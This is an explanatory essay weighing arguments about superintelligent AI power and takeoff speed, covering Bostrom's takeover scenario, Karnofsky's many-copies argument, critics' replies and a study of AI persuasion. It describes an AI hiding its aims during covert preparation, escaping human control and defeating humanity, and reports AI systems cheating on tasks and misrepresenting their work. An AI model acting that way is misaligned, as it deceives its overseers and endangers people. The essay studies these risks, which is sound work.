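# Could a superintelligent AI with internet access achieve almost any goal, and how suddenly could one appear?

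## The argument and the terms it uses

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds the best humans in almost every intellectual domain. Mathematicians, novelists and philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about what would happen if somebody built one. In one version of the argument, a superintelligence with internet access could achieve almost any goal, because it could persuade people to act for it and break into the computers that run much of the world. In this version, it might also arrive with very little warning, perhaps overnight, because an AI system good enough at AI research could improve itself, and each improvement would speed up the next.

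Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for laymen that loosely follows Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that a superintelligence could do harm even if it started as one program on one computer. Alexander points out that humans completely control lions, which are stronger and faster, and that intelligence is the only advantage humans have. A single human dropped among lions without tools would die, but a superintelligence would have all of human civilization to work through. It could win followers by talking, as demagogues have done, or copy itself across the world's computers and bargain from that position. As an example of what a person can gain through the internet alone, Alexander cites Satoshi Nakamoto, the unknown inventor of Bitcoin, who posted a design to a forum, kept a store of the currency and became a multibillionaire.

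On speed, Alexander imagines an AI that makes a breakthrough in AI research every nine days and becomes about 10% faster with each one. Within roughly three months, it is making a breakthrough every second. This result holds only if later breakthroughs are no harder to find than early ones, and much of the later dispute is about that condition.

### Three claims and the systems they concern

The argument makes three claims, and they need different evidence:

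- about power: a superintelligence with internet access could achieve almost any goal;
- about generality: today's AI systems, which are still partly narrow, could become general;
- about speed: the change could take days or hours.

Narrow AI performs well only in the domain its developers built or trained it for, such as one board game. General AI can learn and perform most kinds of intellectual work that people do. A superintelligence is a general AI far above the human range, so Bostrom does not count the chess program Deep Fritz as one. His definition leaves open what the system runs on and whether it is conscious. The philosopher David Chalmers requires much more in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. A stricter definition makes it easier to believe that a superintelligence could achieve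 almost any goal, but harder to believe that one could appear suddenly.

Most of the leading AI systems today are language models, which are neural networks that learn from text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A training run is the computation that produces a new model, and it can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. Most current agents are language models with such tools.

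These systems fit neither of the old categories well, because they can do far more than a chess program but fall short of general AI as defined above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. It describes their abilities as "jagged", meaning that a system may excel at a hard task and fail at an easier one.

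### How fast is a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In Bostrom's account, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends when the machine's intelligence vastly exceeds that of all humanity combined. When takeoff will begin and how long it will last are separate questions, so someone can expect human-level AI to be a century away and still expect takeoff to last only a few hours.

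Bostrom sorts takeoffs by duration, and what interests him is how much people could do in the time.

| Takeoff | Duration | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try different approaches in turn, train new experts, negotiate treaties |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply the institutions and defences they already have, with little time to build new ones |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Almost nothing beyond what they prepared in advance |

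In a moderate takeoff, a small group of insiders might keep the news to themselves. In a fast takeoff, it might be too late to act by the time anyone notices anything unusual.

Bostrom grants that a fast takeoff has no precedent. The Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries, and the Agricultural Revolution took longer. He still thinks a slow takeoff is improbable, because he expects far more effort to go into improving AI once it nears human level, with the AI itself eventually supplying much of it. He also sees no strong reason for the work to get harder at that point. The experts in the surveys he reports were more cautious, together giving a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI and 75% within thirty years.

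In one example, Bostrom imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed, and that masters the Library of Congress within weeks. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a summary of his chapter for a reading group, listed the assumptions behind his case for a short takeoff and said that she did not think the argument held. In the discussion below the summary, one participant asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, on its way to human level. This is roughly what happened, since developers trained language models on huge amounts of internet text well before anyone had general AI. A future system therefore cannot depend on easy gains from reading it. Sudden gains could still come from other sources, such as a single missing insight into how to design such systems.

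People also use the word "fast" loosely. Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Most of that range falls under Bostrom's moderate takeoff. So evidence for an intelligence explosion is not by itself evidence that one could happen overnight.

### Good's argument of 1965

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from I. J. Good, a mathematician who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's code-breaking team during the Second World War. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could build successors that improve on it. Good considers it beyond question that an intelligence explosion would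 follow and that humans would soon be far outclassed. He concludes that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers quotes this passage but leaves out the final condition.

Good gives a definition, observes that designing machines is intellectual work, and draws an inference from the two. The inference needs much more than these, and Chalmers has set out what else it requires.

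Good's argument starts with a machine already above human level, which he expected by 2000, and does not explain how anyone would build it. Chalmers addresses this with what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that is itself easy for people to improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Machine learning probably is, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. If human-level AI comes from an extendible method, improving that method should produce more intelligent AI.

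The inference also assumes that intelligence can be measured and compared between systems. Chalmers shows that the argument can survive without this assumption. He assumes only that programming ability is self-amplifying, meaning that better programmers can build still better programmers. Programming ability would then explode, and other abilities would rise with it to the extent that they correlate with it. It is an open question whether the capacity for science, or for taking over the world, correlates with programming ability, and the answer bears directly on the claim about power.

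Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis the most crucial assumption. It holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Diminishing returns could make it false. In his example, a 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but intelligence levels off about 21% above its starting point, so there is no explosion.

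A disaster, a lack of motivation, or people who actively prevent the work could also stop a system from using a capacity it has. Chalmers calls these defeaters. The passage also gives no timetable. Chalmers notes that his reconstruction of the argument supports "soon after" only with a further premise, that the machines will run on much faster hardware than the brain. He treats growth in intelligence and speed as logically independent. He stipulates that "soon after" means "within decades", which he calls conservative, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable.

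Good's passage also doesn't mention a computer network. The timeline in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) shows that the other parts of the modern argument appeared separately. Turing wrote in 1951 that once machines began to think, they would soon surpass people, and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In 1970, Good explained that switching off the power might not work because the machine could recommend who should operate it and that they be paid well. His explanation covers the persuasion half of the claim about power, and the hacking half appears in Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), in which a program learns to break into computers, spreads through them, and later works out how to make itself more intelligent.

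The philosopher David Thorstad names Chalmers, Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the idea's defenders, and reports that a nontrivial minority of AI researchers endorse it. Chan and 21 co-authors, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but think it is sufficient reason for governments to prepare.

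### How the claims depend on one another

The claim about power concerns what a superintelligence could do if one existed. It could be true even if AI stays narrow forever, but it would then have almost no practical importance.

The claim about generality could also be true on its own. Today's systems might broaden over several decades into general or even superhuman AI and still face obstacles that intelligence does not remove. Chan and colleagues themselves say that even generally superhuman systems might not speed up technology much, because scientific experiments, supply chains for specialized materials and compliance with regulation all take time.

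The claim about speed is also independent of the others. Even if nobody ever finds a way to build a human-level system, and even if a superintelligence would have much less influence over the world than Alexander supposes, it could still be true that any system that reached human level would far surpass it within a day. Go provides a small-scale precedent for sudden progress without generality, in a program that could only play Go. Alexander recounts that no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and that in March 2016 the program beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

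In the argument as a whole, though, the claims depend on each other. Power matters mainly if AI becomes general, although a system that was superhuman only at hacking could still do great damage. Chan and colleagues think AI may become superhuman in fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it does so in general. Speed determines whether people have time to respond, and it also affects how plausible the claim about power is. People usually imagine a superintelligence facing today's world, with today's software and defenders. After a thirty-year takeoff, it would face a world full of AI systems nearly as capable as itself, many of them working for the defence. An overnight takeoff would leave no time for these defences to develop. Chan and colleagues expect that in largely digital fields, threats and countermeasures could both move at the speed of AI.

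### The present systems and the eight cases

As of December 2026, AI agents with internet access are widely used, and their abilities are very uneven. The best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from a few seconds in 2023, and in some situations they predict better than experts which research ideas will work. Chan and colleagues also report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the weaknesses of leading systems included counting the objects in a picture and reasoning about physical space.

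No superintelligence exists to observe, so the evidence comes from eight cases that each test one premise. Four concern power. Bostrom's takeover scenario lays out the steps a superintelligence would have to complete. Experiments that compared AI with expert human persuaders are evidence about the step that requires persuading people, and the wave of AI-assisted hacking in 2026 is evidence about the step that requires hacking computers. Laboratory work on protein design tests how far a system can affect the physical world from a computer. One case concerns generality and compares AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, with language models. The last three concern speed: a mathematical model of AI research that speeds itself up, the philosopher Toby Ord's analysis of whether a jump could happen overnight, and AI companies' own measurements in 2026 of how much AI accelerates their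 research.

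## Bostrom's scenario of a takeover by a superintelligence

Chapters 5 and 6 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contain the best-known attempt to explain in detail how a superintelligence could achieve its goals. Bostrom lists the abilities it would need to take control of the world and sketches the order in which it might use them. Taking control of the world is harder than achieving most goals, so a system that could do it against human opposition could presumably achieve most other goals too.

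### The six cognitive superpowers

Bostrom calls these abilities cognitive superpowers. *Superintelligence 8*, a summary of chapter 6 for a reading group, lists six of them and what each would be good for in a takeover:

| Superpower | Use in a takeover |
|---|---|
| Intelligence amplification | Making itself more intelligent |
| Strategizing | Reaching distant goals and overcoming opposition |
| Social manipulation | Winning support, influencing what people do, escaping human control |
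| Hacking | Stealing hardware, money and infrastructure, escaping human control |
| Technology research | Creating military force, surveillance or space transport |
| Economic productivity | Earning money to spend on the takeover |

Bostrom applies the word "super" only to a system that substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of global civilization. A program that hacked better than any human would not have the hacking superpower unless it could also beat all the world's security engineers working together with all their software. A system with these superpowers could therefore defeat its opponents almost by definition, but it is an open question whether any system could have them.

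A system would not need to start with all six abilities. One that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills it lacked. One that was very good at earning money could pay people to do the research, and one that was very good at manipulation could persuade them to do it.

These conversions are less certain when the skill the AI lacks is dealing with opponents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might cause a civilizational catastrophe, distinguishes skill at technical problems from strategic competence, which is the ability to anticipate how others will respond and to adapt when a first move fails. Any account of an AI overcoming human resistance has to explain why the AI would have this competence. Bostrom's answer is that a superhuman researcher could build it. That seems plausible for skills an AI can practise against copies of itself, but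 less so for skills it can learn only by dealing with real governments and armies, because such practice is slow and might expose the AI.

### The stages of the takeover

The scenario begins with what Bostrom calls the pre-criticality phase, in which researchers build a seed AI, an early system that can help improve itself, but still do most of the work. In the recursive self-improvement phase, the AI takes over most of that work and sets off an intelligence explosion, during which it may develop any superpowers it still lacks.

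In the next phase, covert preparation, the AI makes a robust long-term plan, behaves cooperatively so that nobody interferes, and escapes from human control if it needs to. In the last phase, overt implementation, it no longer needs secrecy and carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing the humans at the outset to remove opposition. It could do this without hating anyone, because people are in the way of the plan or might be later.

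The covert phase makes the scenario hard to test, because a system that shared its developers' aims and one that was waiting for its chance would both behave well. But the AI has to hide its aims from people who have just spent the earlier phases studying and modifying it. If the self-improvement takes years, they have many chances to catch a less capable version making a mistake.

Bostrom also asks how much ability a system would need after it had taken over. He imagines a "wise singleton", an agent that is patient, careful about risks to its own survival, internally coordinated and without opponents. He thinks human intelligence would be enough for such an agent to gain control of much of the accessible universe. He estimates that this would give it enough matter and energy for at least 10^85 computational operations, the equivalent of 10^58 emulated human lives.

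If human intelligence is enough for a patient, united and unopposed agent to achieve nearly anything, as this part of the chapter implies, then the main obstacle to people's goals is other people who want something else. A superintelligence would face the same opposition until it had defeated those people, so the scenario depends heavily on the step in which it does that.

### Decisive strategic advantage

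Chapter 5 defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. An AI could hold one, as could a company or government that controlled an AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a state using such an advantage to stop every other AI program by force, while promising the losers noninterference and a share of the benefits.

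In Bostrom's account, whether the leading project gets such an advantage depends on how its lead compares with the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

History offers no clear example of such a takeover. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), which covers chapter 5 of Bostrom's book, one participant proposed the brief American monopoly on atomic bombs. Another doubted that a few bombs would have been enough, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942. Grace added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group inside it would have found domination much harder. A third participant cited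 Bostrom's point that a government with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not attack, but an AI indifferent to risk might.

The participants also discussed an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One of them thought this requirement too strong, because the team could instead target key assets such as armies, or steal wealth faster than the world economy grew. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied that even a 10,000-fold increase would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output. (A billion dollars times 10,000 is 10 trillion, and the world produced around 80 trillion a year at the time.) He thought existing powers were more likely to confiscate the assets of a firm that had grown too rich than to have their own wealth stolen by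 it.

He thought a decisive advantage could realistically come only from an abrupt change in what counts as valuable. If AI research suddenly became most of what mattered, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might end up with 90%. The change would have to be fast and unexpected. Without a rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

### The argument as premises

The philosopher Gregor Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructs the whole book as a set of premises and puts chapter 6 into a single one: an early superintelligence would have both the intellect and the physical reach to take control of everything on earth, people included. This premise is easier to test when split up:

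1. A superintelligence can turn its intelligence into money, allies, access to computers and new technology.
2. A network connection is enough for it to start.
3. No opponent, whether a person, a government or another AI, can match it.

If all of these hold, the system can get control of whatever its goal requires, as long as the goal is physically possible. Betz uses separate premises to address whether it would try to.

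The support for conversion is that people do it all the time, by selling intellectual work, founding companies, winning elections, finding security flaws and inventing things. They already do much of this remotely, which supports the claim about the network connection. The claim that no opponent can match the system follows from Bostrom's definition of a superpower if a system can acquire one, and for that he relies on the intelligence explosion. The claim about power therefore depends in part on the claim about speed, although the two looked independent.

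If intelligence means the ability to achieve your goals across a wide range of domains, a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal by definition. Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, recalls giving someone this definition and being asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world. Bostrom's claim has content only if intelligence means something narrower, such as performance at intellectual work, which might or might not lead to power over the world.

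People often cite the conquests of Mexico and Peru as evidence that a small group can win allies and overthrow a much larger society. Cortés and Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Participants in the 2014 discussion objected that epidemics greatly weakened the empires and that many local rebels joined the Spaniards, wrongly expecting to benefit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, replied some years afterwards that an AI would have such help too. Its takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a good reply to the point about allies, but nobody in the exchange argued that the Spaniards were more intelligent than the people they conquered. The example shows that a small force with some advantage can gain a lot from other people's quarrels, but not whether intelligence alone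 would be enough of an advantage.

### People with hands

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the premise about the network connection in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that being confined to an internet-connected computer would not limit an AI much, because it could pay, blackmail, trick or simply ask people to help it. Crime bosses have run their organizations from prison in similar ways. They also expect companies to put AI systems in charge of robots voluntarily, and think a superintelligence might not need robots if it had a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory.

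Two of their examples come from language models that were not trying to recruit anyone. When OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, many of them demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers. In the other example, a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

Both examples show that text from a machine can influence large numbers of people. They are weaker evidence about a takeover, because the people risked almost nothing. The parade-goers thought they were going to a parade, and GPT-4o's users wanted a product they liked. Getting someone to commit a serious crime, or to keep a secret from the police for a year, is much harder. Experiments on AI persuasion have so far measured milder effects.

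The premise that a superintelligence would have internet access has become easier to accept since 2014, when people still discussed whether developers would keep an advanced AI on an isolated machine. Companies now routinely put AI agents online, so a future system would probably not have to escape to reach the internet. How much it could then do in the physical world depends on laboratories, factories and how long experiments take.

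### A version without superintelligence

Holden Karnofsky, a grantmaker, thought that the danger did not depend on superpowers. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that AIs have roughly human abilities and asks how many there would be.

His estimate uses a framework by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which training a system takes far more computation than running it. The number of copies is then a simple ratio:

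*copies running for a year = computation used in training ÷ computation one copy uses in a year*

Karnofsky estimates that if the first human-level system is trained in about 2036, the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware and research how to run more copies on the same hardware, so he expects their number to reach billions. He compares them to a population of highly skilled people on another planet who are trying to bring down civilization over the internet.

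This version drops the premise that no opponent can match the system, because some humans are as capable as any single AI in it. It also relies much less on the premise about conversion, since ordinary skilled people already turn their work into money, allies and technology. However, Karnofsky's version requires the copies to be very numerous and to cooperate against humans, which he stipulates for the sake of the argument.

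The number of copies is sensitive to the ratio. If a human-level system needed a hundred times more computation to do a year's work than Karnofsky assumed, perhaps because it had to reason at length about every step, there would be a few million copies rather than a few hundred million. That would still be a very large workforce, but no longer comparable in size to humanity.

He says that turning off the servers would make things harder for the AIs, but that a large population of them would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, for instance with the help of human allies. He also expects some warning signs, but points out that revolutions have them too, and that people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success.

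### Does intelligence yield power?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that intelligence alone gives an AI power. Their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil the same year, defines capability as the capacity to solve specified tasks correctly and power as the ability to modify the environment. Capability is a property of the system, but its power depends on where people deploy it, and people can decide not to give it any. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to have strong business reasons for keeping AI under supervision, and want regulation to strengthen those reasons where necessary.

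Their later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) applies this to self-improvement. Many of the limits on what an AI can do lie outside it, in laws, organizations and the willingness of others to cooperate, so an AI cannot remove them by redesigning itself. This is a gap in Bostrom's scenario, because becoming a thousand times better at programming does not give an AI a bank account, a factory or the right to give orders to a police force.

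But Kapoor and Narayanan's argument assumes that people will withhold power from AI, and people are already granting it a good deal. Their examples of power, as distinct from capability, are taking actions on the internet, directing experiments, and giving directions to humans. The first is now an ordinary product feature. They also believe that people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that this isn't particularly hard. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply from May 2026, calls it deeply wrong to see AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Outside limits help only if they hold against a system that is looking for ways around them. Whether they do is more an empirical question about security than a question about the meaning of "power".

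Patel also distinguishes intelligence from power, using a political example. In his view, Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate and that government gives him authority, which has little to do with his brain. Physicists do not run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although a Britain full of people like him built a global empire. Patel concludes that automated firms will outcompete everyone else in normal capitalist ways, and that it is wrong to picture a single AI outthinking everyone.

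One reader answered that thousands of near-identical copies of an AI would be a collective, and could combine a physicist's knowledge with a politician's feel for people. Patel's example is compatible with this, because if intelligence mainly benefits groups, a system that can turn itself into a group has an advantage that Trevithick never had. Patel's objection still applies to timing, since companies currently train AI for tasks such as coding, which bring little authority. An AI might therefore become a brilliant scientist long before it became a successful politician.

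An AI could also get authority without earning it, by helping people who already have it. If power comes from institutions, the most dangerous allies for an AI would be the people who already run them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a takeover is surely easier if the AIs are assisting willing humans who already have a lot of power. Attempts by people to seize a country or a company with the help of AI would therefore probably come earlier than attempts by AI alone.

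### Why clever people do not rule the world

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, finds few signs that greater intelligence outweighs other advantages. People with an IQ of 130 earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. Elected politicians are only slightly smarter than their voters. Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world.

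Grace doubts the objection that humans are too similar in ability for comparisons between them to tell us anything about a superintelligence. She points to chess, where human ability spans a wide range by two measures. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo rating scale, and the estimates she found put the gap between an amateur and a player who moves at random at between 400 and 2,800 points. Computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997.

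She also argues that people tend to compare an AI with one person and then credit it with the achievements of a society. The Manhattan Project took around a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann among them. An entity somewhat smarter than a person should not be expected to produce better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. Corporations already pursue goals with abilities far beyond any individual's, yet they have not taken over. Someone who thinks AI is different has to identify the difference, which might be that corporations consist of people who can refuse to go along.

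*Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* (Jenner and Treutlein, 2022) argues that existing work already answers Grace's objections or that they disappear under a slightly different version of the argument. The claim about power is easy to revise in this way, because most of Grace's examples concern systems slightly above human level. She says that AIs slightly more capable in total than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, and that AIs as capable as a million present-day civilizations probably could. Bostrom's scenario concerns a system near the upper end of that range. Her objection therefore does little to weaken the claim that a full superintelligence would be powerful, but it counts more against the idea that a system just past human level could start the process on its own, against everyone, before it had grown much further.

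Greater intelligence also brings little improvement on some tasks. Grace's examples include tic-tac-toe, which people already play perfectly, and the weather, where small disturbances grow until no forecaster can predict the result. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation of agents searching for productive hypotheses. When the remaining tasks were easy, a superintelligent agent was only 1.8 times as fast as a regular one. When the task was hard, with 75% noise, it was 7.5 times as fast. The superintelligent agent needed 12 steps in the easy case and 13 in the hard one, so the ratio rose almost entirely because the regular agent slowed down.

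These numbers depend on how the model was set up, and they count steps, not time. A system that took each step a thousand times faster than a person would finish much more than 7.5 times as fast, unless the steps were experiments that it couldn't speed up. Still, the model gives reason to doubt that a vastly more intelligent agent would get vastly more done at everything.

### Humans and chimpanzees

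Bostrom opens Chapter 6 with the analogy behind his scenario, which many readers find more persuasive than any of the premises. He argues that humans dominate other animals because of a slightly expanded set of mental faculties, so a mind with a much larger advantage over us should be extremely powerful. The survival of chimpanzees, like that of Alexander's lions, now depends largely on what people decide.

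In a reply quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis says that Bostrom ignores the much larger growth in brain size and complexity that came before humans and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a man's relation to a mouse. Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant's relation to a mouse, since elephants have far bigger brains than mice but do not rule them.

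It is also unclear which human faculty made the difference. Bostrom says that our extra faculties allowed better cultural transmission, so each generation could pass on what it had learned. One commenter on the summary asks why general intelligence should then get the credit, when improvements specific to storing and communicating information might have been enough. Grace illustrates the point in a later essay by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius who may struggle all day to get a pot of water, with Bob, an average American of today who can order drinks from across the oceans because he has the discoveries of everyone who lived in between.

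In the discussion, one participant claimed that a human of 20,000 years ago had capabilities closer to a chimpanzee's than to those of a modern person with the internet. Another objected that Stone Age humans had already spread over the whole planet, which chimpanzees never did. Both have a point, because some mental difference gave humans an early advantage, and accumulated knowledge then multiplied it many times over.

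An AI would have some advantages over early humans. It would start with most of humanity's written knowledge instead of having to collect it over thousands of years, and its copies could share what they learned far more easily than people can. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. But an AI would have to overcome opponents who had built it, owned the machines it ran on and had read books about the danger, whereas chimpanzees did not know that humans would overtake them and could not prepare for it.

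The analogy makes it plausible that a difference in minds can lead to an enormous difference in power. But it is too weak to show that a superintelligence could achieve almost any goal, because it is a single case, the difference in power took many thousands of years to develop, and we can't use it to work out how much more power a further gain in intelligence would bring.

### Rivals and defenders with AI of their own

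Unless takeoff is very fast, people will already be using slightly weaker AIs when a superintelligence appears. Grace imagines incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence attorneys, with the balance in the courtroom much as before. She also notes that an AI should be compared with people who have the best AI tools, and that the gap is smaller than it would be with unaided people.

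Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar argument about countries. They argue that AI capabilities spread quickly because hundreds of thousands of specialists know how to build the systems and private companies can't keep secrets at that scale. In May 2025 they estimated that Chinese companies were at most 6 to 12 months behind the leading American ones. They therefore do not expect any country to hold a lasting advantage, and think it matters more which country puts AI to good use.

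How much a six-month lead matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. If it lasts two days, the leader has a superintelligence for nearly half a year before the runner-up's takeoff begins. If it lasts ten years at a steady pace, the runner-up is never behind by more than 5% of the takeoff. Christiano thought in 2014 that a sophisticated AI might do well in a military conflict with an unprepared world, but said he would be quite surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. In computer security, attackers and defenders have since begun using AI against each other.

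Karnofsky does not think a balance of power between companies and governments would help. He thinks the important factor is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. If the AIs' goals differ from ours and the AIs are willing to coordinate with one another, it makes no difference that many owners think they control them.

The dispute then depends on whether the defenders' AI systems would side with them or with the attacker. AIs with different goals have reasons to oppose each other as well as to cooperate, and one that exposed a rival's plot might benefit. But if the defenders rented the same model as everyone else, the system guarding their network could be a copy of the one trying to break in.

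## Experiments that matched AI against expert human persuaders

An AI with only a network connection would need people to do things for it, which is why Bostrom lists social manipulation among the superpowers a superintelligent AI could have. Researchers can compare how well current language models and expert human persuaders change people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report the most thorough comparison so far in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four preregistered experiments (they published the design before collecting any data), in which 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations.

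### How the contests worked

In the first three experiments, each participant rated one of ten stances on British policy from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement), discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and then rated it again. Each rating was the average of three questions. The researchers did not tell participants which kind of partner they had. A typical conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes.

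People's answers can also drift for reasons that have nothing to do with argument, such as having to think about the same question twice. A control group therefore chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral, non-political topic, and only the difference between the groups counts as persuasion:

*persuasive effect = average final rating after a persuasive chat − average final rating after a control chat*

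The actual calculation also adjusts for the issue, each person's first rating, and how many of these chats they had already had. An effect of 5 means people ended up 5 points closer to the persuader's side than they otherwise would have.

The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. The baseline group was 132 ordinary crowd workers, who earned £12 an hour. To find gifted amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round elimination tournament with 1,154 entrants and hired 87 of the best at £24 an hour. They also hired 56 competitive debaters at £30 an hour. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They did about eight hours of paid research and voted on which stances everybody would argue. The last group was 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who earned £140 an hour. Most of them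 had already held thousands of persuasive conversations. The best performers among the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers won prizes of up to £1,000. Tournament winners and debaters also got a larger bonus the better they did relative to the AI.

The AI persuaders were several leading models of the time, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, which were told to argue from facts and evidence. They moved people by about 13 points, more than any human group did.

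| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Forty-three of the debaters came back to practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could be chance. (The 4.1 in the table compares them with the AI's result in that experiment alone. Calculated the same way, the lead before coaching was 6.0.)

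Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and the highest of the 318 estimates was 4 points below the AI's. The AI was also more persuasive on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Among participants who initially opposed a stance, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% of those who talked with humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

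In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control chat, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. Much of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts, since the share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers.

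### Why the AI won

The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. So in the second experiment, the researchers also limited some AI persuaders to replies of about 55 words, sent after about 92 seconds. These AI persuaders' lead over the coached debaters was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to +1.6 points.

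If the AI had won through special insight into its listeners, it should have kept some of its lead, since an argument suited to a particular person need not be longer than any other. The slowed AI mostly gave less information, making about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the analysis accounted for the number of claims, whether the persuader was an AI made no detectable difference.

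It is less clear why more claims persuade people. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might simply look like a strong case. A persuader who makes 37 claims might also be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular listener. In that case, an AI that makes many claims would not need to know in advance which one will work.

I doubt that a simple count of claims is the whole explanation, though.

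The coached debaters reportedly made 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of four or five. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen their claims well, or answered the other person more directly. The speed limit cut explanations and examples as well as claims, so the experiment is better evidence that quantity matters in general than it is for any particular way of counting it.

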